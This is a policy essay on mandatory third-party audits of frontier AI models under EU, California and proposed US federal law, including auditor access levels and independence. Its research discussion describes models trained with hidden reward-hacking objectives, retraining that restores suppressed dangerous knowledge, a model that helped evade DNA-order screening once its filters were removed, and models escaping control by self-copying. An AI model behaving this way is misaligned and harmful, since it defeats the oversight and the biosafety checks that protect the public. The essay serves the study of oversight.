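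The AI Office also has few people to do the testing. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for 100, and advised the Commission to copy the British institute's higher pay and faster hiring. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Office can also draw on its scientific panel and on Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist it appointed as lead scientific adviser.

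That may be enough to examine a few models a year, since the Code's drafters expected only about 5 to 15 providers to fall under its safety chapter. A right of access for researchers would bring in many more applications. Someone with technical knowledge would have to judge whether each project needed the requested access and whether the laboratory could keep it secure.

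## Mandatory outside testing in United States law

Federal law in the United States does not require frontier AI developers to let outsiders test their models. Legislators who want to change that mostly favour either requiring developers to hire government-licensed private auditors or having a government agency test the models itself. Members of Congress have introduced bills of both kinds. California has begun to set up a system of private auditors but does not require developers to use it.

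### Regulatory markets

The theory behind licensed auditors owes much to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed technical rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves answer to nobody. They propose to divide the work:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate for some kind of accident.
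2. It licenses private regulators that can show how their methods would achieve that outcome.
3. It requires every developer to hire one of these regulators, but lets the developer choose.
4. It checks the private regulators' results and takes away the licence of any that fall short.

A private regulator can win clients from its rivals by finding a cheaper way to catch dangerous behaviour. It could also win them by being lenient, which the threat of losing its licence is meant to prevent. England and Wales have a partial precedent in legal services, where the Legal Services Board oversees several regulators of lawyers and some firms can choose their regulator.

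The design works best if the government can measure the outcome. It can count crashes by self-driving cars, but AI catastrophes are rare, so a lenient private regulator might have a perfect record for years. Measuring the risk beforehand is also difficult. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, explains in its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously hard to build, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. The government would therefore have to judge private regulators by their methods, which takes the technical expertise that Hadfield and Clark think it lacks.

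### California's rules for AI auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 controls who may sell AI audits in the state, and SB 813 creates an optional state credential for auditors with special expertise. Both concern the "covered AI audit", which examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

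SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. A firm hired by Anthropic to check whether the company follows its framework would probably be conducting a covered audit. A chemist hired by Anthropic to see whether a model will help with nerve agents probably would not, because she is testing the model, not the company's controls. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), also defines an AI auditor as someone who audits on behalf of a third party, so a researcher who tests a chatbot for her own study doesn't seem to need the state's approval.

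| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it applies to | Anyone who offers or conducts covered audits | Auditors who want to become IVOs |
| What the auditor must do | Register and describe its services, qualifications and procedures | Show expertise in assessing AI risks and submit its tests and methods |
| Independence | No interest that would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity | No operational or management dependence on the company assessed |
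| Penalty | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General | Suspension or loss of the credential |

From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may conduct covered audits, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. An engineer who ran a developer's safety tests and then joined an auditor could not audit those tests for a year, but could audit a competitor immediately.

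An audit report must state its scope, results and limitations, whether the company followed its own safety standards, and what the company should do about any faults. The auditor must sign and date a statement of compliance, and keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years, which would help investigators learn what the auditor saw before an accident.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency chooses IVOs. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market-rate fees, but not fees that depend on the result. The agency's procedures for suspending or removing an IVO must take account of conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and weak cybersecurity. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know which tests are practical, but their participation could also make developers'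 existing habits the official standard, as Edelman's theory predicts.

SB 813 leaves out two parts of Hadfield and Clark's design. It doesn't set an outcome for IVOs to achieve, and it explicitly makes hiring one optional for developers. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework. AB 1405 doesn't require audits either. Demand for IVOs will therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as from investors, or from developers who hope an audit will help them in court.

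Earlier attempts to require audits failed. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits from 2026. A draft of SB 53, a later California bill, would have required them from 2030, but the final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. New York's legislature removed an audit requirement from the RAISE Act, its frontier AI law, before passing it in 2025.

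### The governor's order on embedded auditors

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed them up. SB 813 had given the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs, and the order moved that deadline to 1 May 2027. Mondaq's summary gives two different dates for opening the registry of auditors, 1 May 2027 in one passage and 1 December 2027 in another. Either date would give auditors more than a year to register before registration becomes compulsory.

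The order also asked for advice on much stronger measures. By 16 November 2026, the agency had to send the governor's office recommendations, developed with national experts, on whether to:

- place IVOs on site at frontier developers
- have IVOs verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- require a "kill switch" that the government has verified
- make developers report incidents in which they lose control of a model.

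The deadline only required the agency to send the experts' recommendations to the governor, so the agency could have met it without publishing them.

An embedded IVO would do much the same work as METR's six employees at Anthropic, but the developer could not end the arrangement at will. Newsom can direct state agencies, but he would generally need the legislature to impose a new duty like this on private companies.

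### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal for mandatory audits is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. As set out in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), it divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

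| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
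| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed IVO for ongoing assessment |

The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

The annual auditor and the IVO have different jobs. Suppose a developer's framework promises two days of testing for biological risks before each launch. If the developer tested for two days, the annual auditor would report that it had complied, but the IVO would have to judge whether two days was enough.

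The IVO would base that judgement on whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

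This gives private assessors a common goal, as Hadfield and Clark recommend, but the goal is vague. If a model could speed up cancer research and slightly raise the chance of an engineered epidemic, two IVOs could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risk. The developer could then hire the IVO that judged the model more favorably.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. An applicant would have to show that its methods are adequate and that it is independent of the whole AI industry, whereas SB 813 requires independence only from the company under assessment. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified failed to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This exception would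 give IVOs a good reason to put their concerns in writing.

The strict independence rule could exclude evaluators that work with OpenAI, such as METR and Apollo Research. That would depend largely on whether the Under Secretary's regulations treat their agreements with the company as ties to the industry or as ordinary auditing work.

### What a $6 billion developer would owe

Suppose a company has trained a model above the computing threshold, and over the past 36 months has had $6 billion in revenue and spent $12 billion on AI. It is a very large frontier developer and has every duty in the table. If its revenue were $4 billion, it would be only a large frontier developer, despite the same spending, and would not need an IVO.

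The duties would phase in slowly. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the company would have until 1 March 2028 to publish its framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire its first annual auditor. The deadline for hiring an IVO depends on when one is available. If on 1 December 2027 the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with room for a client, the company would have until 1 December 2028 to hire one. The IVO must report at least every six months, so the public might not see its first report until the middle of 2029.

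The company would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for the assessment. The company could impose security rules narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would describe any important limits on access in its report.

Now suppose the IVO finds that the company's monitoring would probably miss a model that was copying itself to outside computers. The bill sets out what happens next:

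1. The IVO sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the problem.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

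The company must justify its redactions. If the federal Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction goes too far, the Under Secretary must review it. METR has no such official to turn to when it disagrees with Anthropic about a redaction.

The bill does less to make the company fix the fault. A company that refused access or failed to hire an IVO could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but the bill doesn't list ignoring an IVO's recommendation as a violation. The Under Secretary's regulations could require some corrective action. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", which an IVO would have to refer within 72 hours of finding it. A serious weakness that was not yet an emergency could remain unfixed if the regulations didn't cover it.

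The penalties may also be too small. A company that spends $12 billion over 36 months spends about $11 million a day, so it might rather pay $1 million a day in penalties for a while than delay an important launch. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Miranda Bogen, who leads AI governance work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, makes the general point that outside testers can't change what companies do unless other tools support them.

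The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. Without this protection, most organisations might refuse the work because one disaster could bankrupt them. But an IVO that was merely careless would face little penalty beyond the possible loss of its licence.

### State laws and the bill's prospects

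As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would prohibit states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws this clause targets. The federal system would supersede any audit requirement such a law placed on developers. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and set rules for the AI their agencies buy.

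California's new laws on auditors might survive even this version, because AB 1405 regulates auditors rather than developers and SB 813 doesn't require developers to do anything. A future California law that forced developers to accept embedded IVOs almost certainly wouldn't survive.

Preemption has been the bill's most disputed part. A June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted state rules for three years, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The sponsors then narrowed the clause to catastrophic risks, and the consumer group Public Knowledge now supports the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. OpenAI also supports it. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, calls the bill the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification.

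In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to the bill's preemption clause and points out that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of the new rules. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that anyone may report a safety incident to the Under Secretary, but that the bill drops the June draft's protection for employees who do so. This omission could also weaken the audits, because an IVO would have a right to speak to staff, but the bill would not protect an engineer whom the company fired for being candid.

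On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. California could then require embedded auditors if its rule counted as more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state's law is more protective. The comparison could be hard if, for example, a state required more frequent audits than the federal law but gave auditors less access.

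As of 29 November, Trahan had not released the full text of the new version, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only two actions on the bill, its introduction and its referral to two committees, both on 23 July. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

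Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That makes mandatory audits more likely to reach a vote. But Trump can veto a bill, and he told foreign leaders in November that his government opposes "any form of robust regulation". The law firm Crowell & Moring concludes in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

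The FRONTIER Act will also face a competing bill. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting one on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He would reject any bill that stops states from going further than federal law.

### Testing by a government agency

Other members of Congress want the government to do the testing. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced models could not release them without taking part, and would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

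Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the American AI Security Act with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, on 10 November 2026. The bill would have the National Security Agency test models. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the agency access to a model before its first release and again after a substantial modification. The agency would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

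If a developer submitted a model on 1 June, the agency would have until 1 July to review it, or until 31 July if it extended the review. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An understaffed agency therefore couldn't hold up a launch indefinitely, but it might let dangerous models through without a review.

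Gottheimer argues that outside organisations can help developers but can't replace the government, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. The point about clearances is strong for weapons, because a private tester may not be allowed to know which step in making a pathogen is the hardest, and so can't tell whether a model has revealed the crucial detail. A government agency also doesn't need to please a developer to be hired again.

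Security clearances matter much less for checking whether a company follows its own framework, monitors its models or listens to its safety staff. Congress could have an agency test models for weapons-related risks and have private auditors review the company. The two designs conflict mainly because their supporters disagree about who should make the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

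Both agency bills would replace a voluntary system. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump asked agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that this framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

### Weak points of both designs

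A private auditor may try to please the developer that hires it. The FRONTIER Act bans fees that depend on the result of the annual audit, but a developer can still replace an auditor it finds too strict. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the industry. These reports would help Congress notice a lack of independence but would not stop a developer from changing auditors. Using a government agency as the auditor avoids this problem because the developer can't switch to another agency.

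Both designs need experts who are in short supply. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire an IVO doesn't begin until the Under Secretary has licensed one with room for a client, so a shortage could postpone the whole system. IVOs could subcontract parts of an assessment, but only to specialists who meet the same conflict-of-interest rules. An agency faces the same shortage and usually pays less than AI companies do.

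Political control is a greater danger for agency testing, as the removal of Collin Burns from CAISI suggests. An administration in open conflict with a developer, as Trump's has been with Anthropic, could use a mandatory review to delay that company's models. Gottheimer's time limits reduce this risk, but a hostile agency could still attach burdensome recommendations to its approval.

Licensing private auditors would also allow political influence, because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, who would decide which IVOs get a licence. But the FRONTIER Act would give developers more protection against a hostile government than Gottheimer's approach seems to. An emergency order to suspend a model would need written reasons, would expire unless the Secretary renewed it, and could be challenged at a hearing and later in court.

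Critics also worry that audits could protect large companies from competition. A September 2026 paper that Bogen co-wrote warns of such "regulatory moats", because a company with thousands of employees can absorb the cost of an audit more easily than a start-up can. The FRONTIER Act addresses this concern fairly well by limiting audits to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. However, a small company could train a dangerous model cheaply and never be audited. If training became much cheaper, only Congress could lower the financial thresholds, because the Under Secretary could only raise them.

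The paper also criticizes industry proposals for outside assessment because they mostly concern catastrophes and may miss harm to civil rights. This criticism applies to both designs, since neither an IVO under the FRONTIER Act nor the National Security Agency under Gottheimer's bill would be concerned with a model that rejected qualified job applicants because of their race.

### Inspections and the Fourth Amendment

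If Congress or a state required audits, a developer might argue that the requirement is unconstitutional. Courts have had little chance to consider laws of this kind. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, but the state replaced the Act in May 2026 before any court ruled. The arguments therefore depend on older cases from other industries.

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as individuals from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors need a warrant to enter a workplace if the owner objects. This warrant is easier to get than one in a criminal case, because the inspector doesn't need to suspect a violation and can rely on a neutral plan for choosing which workplaces to inspect.

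Inspectors may not need a warrant in a "closely regulated" industry. The Supreme Court upheld surprise inspections of car junkyards on this ground in *New York v. Burger* (1987). But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it refused to treat hotels as closely regulated and noted that it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol, firearms, mining and junkyards. A developer could argue that AI has nothing like the long history of regulation in those industries. The government could reply that the Court also considered whether a business poses a clear and significant risk to public welfare, and that frontier AI poses a greater risk than junkyards do.

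The government's stronger argument is that it may not need this exception. Agencies routinely demand business records without a warrant, and courts allow it if the demand is relevant, reasonably specific and within the agency's authority. Under *Patel*, the business must also have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge, to review the demand before it faces a penalty for refusing. A law would probably survive if it let an auditor request test records and let the developer take a disputed request to a judge. Letting an inspector open any file at any time would be much riskier.

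The FRONTIER Act falls between these. It lets an IVO request only reasonably necessary information, but it doesn't provide a quick way to challenge a request before penalties of up to $1 million a day begin. Congress could fix this by suspending the penalty while a judge considers the dispute.

The Fourth Amendment would probably still apply if private auditors did the testing. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests by private railway companies because the government had encouraged the tests and wanted the results. The case for applying it to an IVO is stronger, because federal law would require the developer to admit the IVO and the IVO would report to the Commerce Department.

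### Compelled disclosure and the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services, if the rule is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Courts are much stricter with rules that make a company express an opinion or take a position on a controversial subject.

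Two decisions by the federal appeals court in California show how a developer might challenge an audit law. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court found that the state probably could not require online businesses to write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful material. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it reached a similar conclusion about a law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech, extremism and other disputed categories. A developer could argue that requiring it to explain which catastrophic risks it considers acceptable also compels it to give an opinion.

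The best reply is that giving access is not speech. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold federal funds from universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters equal access. It reasoned that a school does not speak by hosting recruiters. Likewise, a developer does not speak by giving an auditor a login and test records, and the opinion in the audit report is the auditor's.

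That reply works less well for publication. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to summarize the IVO's findings and post the summary on its own website with the redacted report. The government could compare this to the audited accounts that public companies have to file, but those are mostly facts and figures, whereas an IVO would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its dangers. Congress could reduce the risk by having the IVO or the Commerce Department publish the report. The results of specific tests, such as the number of times a model helped a tester with a cyberattack, are also easier to defend than general judgements because they are facts about a product, even if the company finds them embarrassing.

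### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this requirement can apply to trade secrets. Monsanto had given federal regulators health and safety data about its pesticides, and objected to a law that let them disclose some of it and use it when considering competitors' applications.

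The outcome depended on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for such secrets, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. The Court found no taking of data submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978, because Monsanto knew then that the government might use and disclose the data and submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell pesticides.

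The government could make the same argument about AI, because a developer that releases a model after an audit law takes effect knows the conditions. The developer could answer that it has never needed a licence to sell AI, and that the right to sell an ordinary product is not a favour from the government. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court accepted a similar argument from raisin growers, and distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A court would have to decide whether a frontier model is more like an ordinary product or a dangerous one. Congress would strengthen the comparison with pesticides if it limited audits to models that could cause catastrophes.

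The government's best reply is confidentiality, because a training method keeps its commercial value if only an auditor with a duty of secrecy sees it. By contrast, *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients, concerned lists that the state could make public. The FRONTIER Act allows companies to redact trade secrets from published reports and exempts from freedom of information requests the IVO material that the Under Secretary receives. If an official or auditor leaked a secret anyway, the usual constitutional remedy would be to compensate the company, not to strike down the whole system of audits.

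Developers could bring a separate takings claim if a law placed auditors in their offices. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. A developer could point out that an embedded IVO might stay all year. But the Court said its decision did not threaten ordinary health and safety inspections, because the government can often require access as a condition of a permit or licence. California doesn't license frontier developers, so a law that forced them to accept auditors on site would be legally safer if it also created a licence and limited the auditors' access to what they need to check the risks the law covers.

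## How much access and independence a sound test needs

If a law limits auditors to the access they need, someone has to work out how much they need. Evidence on that question comes mostly from AI research. The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from an experiment with polluting factories in western India.

### What deeper access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that a tester who can only type prompts can prove that a model fails but can do little to prove that it won't. There are far too many possible prompts to try, so she has to guess which ones matter. A developer that learns her prompts can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. She also can't test a filter separately from the model behind it.

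Further access helps in different ways:

- With grey-box access, she can use the probability of each possible next word to steer her search for prompts that work.
- With white-box access, she can compute which changes to a prompt bring the model closest to failing, which often produces gibberish that no human would think of typing. She can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples to see whether an ability that the developer suppressed comes back.
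- "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. It tells her where to look. If a narrow group of people rated the model's answers during training, for example, she can test for that group's biases.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. If she can only prompt the model, she can collect examples of balanced answers. White-box access also lets her check whether the model's internal calculations contain any information about the user's politics. If they don't, the model can't tailor its answers to those politics. Finding no such information is stronger evidence than the examples, although a better method of reading the calculations might detect something she missed.

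Casper and colleagues concede that human-written prompts are still among the most effective attacks on language models, and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model's workings thoroughly. Some of these researchers worked for Apollo Research, which would benefit from deeper access.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it gives concrete evidence about the system under audit, works on any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because the right amount of access depends on the claim being tested. An auditor can show with prompts alone that a chatbot gives women worse financial advice than men, but she needs much more access to support a claim that a model can't help anyone make a nerve agent.

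### Later tests of the argument

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, came closest to testing the argument directly. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, exploiting errors in the automated scoring used in AI training, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the aim, but the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not. One team is a very small sample, and the experiment can't show how much the weights alone would have helped.

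*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), by Che, Casper and colleagues, compares methods of attacking openly available models. A model's resistance to retraining and internal changes helped to predict its resistance to new kinds of prompts. Retraining undid leading methods of removing dangerous knowledge within 16 steps. A tester who could only prompt the models might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

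The clearest commercial example is in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio asked several versions of the OpenAI model to help get orders for dangerous DNA past manufacturers' screening. Versions with all their safeguards refused every request. When OpenAI switched off the separate biological filters, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, although previous models had refused them all in the same test. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping, but a user could have applied the same advice to the original. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every time.

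An ordinary customer would have seen only refusals. SecureBio found the fault because it could test the model without the filter, as Casper and colleagues recommend. It didn't need the model's weights. Some of the most useful access may therefore be fairly easy and safe for a developer to give.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit:

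| Level | What the auditor sees | Time | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and some company information | Weeks to a few months | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice |
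| AAL-2 (moderate) | Also some model internals, samples of training records, safety documents and staff across the company | Months | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 (high) | Also all model internals and training data, and any process or decision | Several years | The company hid no training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
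| AAL-4 (very high) | Also tamper-evident records from the hardware, and short-notice inspections by several teams | Continuous | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The auditor relies less on the company's word at each higher level. At AAL-1, she largely believes what the company tells her, including which version it will release. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, for example, bases its main results on a version that SecureBio was told was representative of the one due for launch. At AAL-2, the auditor would check that the model she tested matched the one in use. At AAL-4, she would assume that the company might be lying.

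Deeper access also helps auditors avoid what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which a correct finding about one part of a company leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole. A company's public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal model with wider permissions is not. A new tool or a looser filter can make last month's report out of date. Components that are each safe may be dangerous in combination. Strong security on the public product helps little if a thief can steal the weights from a poorly protected training system and run the model without safeguards.

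In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues rated the best current practice AAL-1. They recommended that level for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. METR's work inside Anthropic now has several features of AAL-2, including access to internal documents and conversations with staff. It falls short of AAL-3 because Anthropic withholds details of model architecture, whereas AAL-3 would let METR examine anything.

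By very rough estimates, an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. Even the highest figure is small for a company that spends billions on AI, so a shortage of experts is likely to be a bigger obstacle than cost.

The levels are useful for describing an audit, but the confidence assigned to each is based on judgement and on practice in other industries. Nobody has counted how many serious faults an AAL-2 audit finds that an AAL-1 audit misses. Many contributors work for evaluators, which would get more business and access if legislators adopted the scale.

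### Time as part of access

An auditor who has deep access for three days may learn less than one who has modest access for a month. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a model can answer the same question differently each time, so evaluators have to repeat their tests, and do so again after each update.

SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on Monday 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings that Friday. It received updated versions, closer to the final product, on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later. SecureBio therefore had at most 15 working days, including about a week with the updated versions, compared with the 20 working days in the European Code of Practice. It had less time with GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April.

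Evaluators still found an important fault in their first week with GPT-6.2 Astra. It is easy to quickly detect that a model agrees to 98% of dangerous requests, but a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations takes longer to find. So does an ability that appears only after retraining, because the evaluator first has to work out how to retrain the model.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has tried to make such limits visible with a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says it follows it by asking for versions without safety filters or safety training, disclosing which versions it had and for how long, and stating whether a lack of access probably affected its judgement. Readers can then give less weight to a rushed test. But disclosure doesn't give the evaluator more time, and a developer in a hurry to launch can accept a report that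 says the test was rushed. A legal minimum for testing time would be more effective, provided the developer had to keep the tested version unchanged until the evaluator finished.

### Evaluators' ties to developers

Under its AEF-1 practices, SecureBio sometimes asks a developer to cover its costs and sometimes takes no money, and it discloses which. It never accepts payment that depends on the result. The developer sees the report before publication and may ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable results. SecureBio also keeps some test questions to itself and compares a model's scores on these with its scores on the others. A large gap would suggest the model had learned the other questions in advance.

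These rules deal well with fees and editing, but an evaluator can depend on a developer without being paid by it. METR has historically taken no fees from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free model access and computing credits. It still needs developers to keep giving it access if it is to study unreleased models, and it acknowledged after its early 2026 pilot that its need for good relationships had made it slower to object to redactions.

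Large consulting firms have a more familiar conflict of interest. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to sell services built on Claude, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 staff to use the model. If Accenture assessed Anthropic's safety practices, a harsh report could hurt sales of a product that its consultants recommend. Even if the assessment team never spoke to the sales team, senior managers would know what both were worth to the firm. Disclosing the conflict would warn readers, and a rule such as AB 1405's ban on interests that impair objectivity might prevent the assignment.

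A small non-profit might lose most of its work if one developer stopped inviting it, while a global firm could survive losing a client. But the firm has more kinds of business to protect, so it is hard to say that either type of evaluator is generally more independent.

### Who pays and who chooses

Today the developer usually chooses the evaluator and, if anyone charges a fee, pays it, which rewards evaluators for being easy to work with.

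Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Philanthropists have paid for much of the work so far, but their support is unpredictable and too small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would convene its founding members to provide the first money. With a pooled fund, no single developer could cut off an evaluator's income after a bad report. But if developers ran the fund together, or still chose their own evaluators, evaluators would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

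A public authority can choose the testers and pay them. SecureBio belongs to a consortium, led by the research organisation FAR.AI, that won a European Commission contract to monitor whether AI makes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats more likely. Over three years, SecureBio will supply existing tests, develop new ones and compare models with human experts. For this work it has to satisfy the Commission, not a developer. But it also tests OpenAI's models before release by agreement with the company, so public money removes only some of its reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

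Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit at AAL-3, but not at the two lower levels. They also want standard terms that make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor. From AAL-2 upwards, they want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction.

### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

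*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the audited company neither chooses nor pays its auditor. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where highly polluting plants had needed a yearly outside audit since 1996. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the regulator.

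The written rules were strict. Audit teams needed new certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants chose and paid their auditors. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

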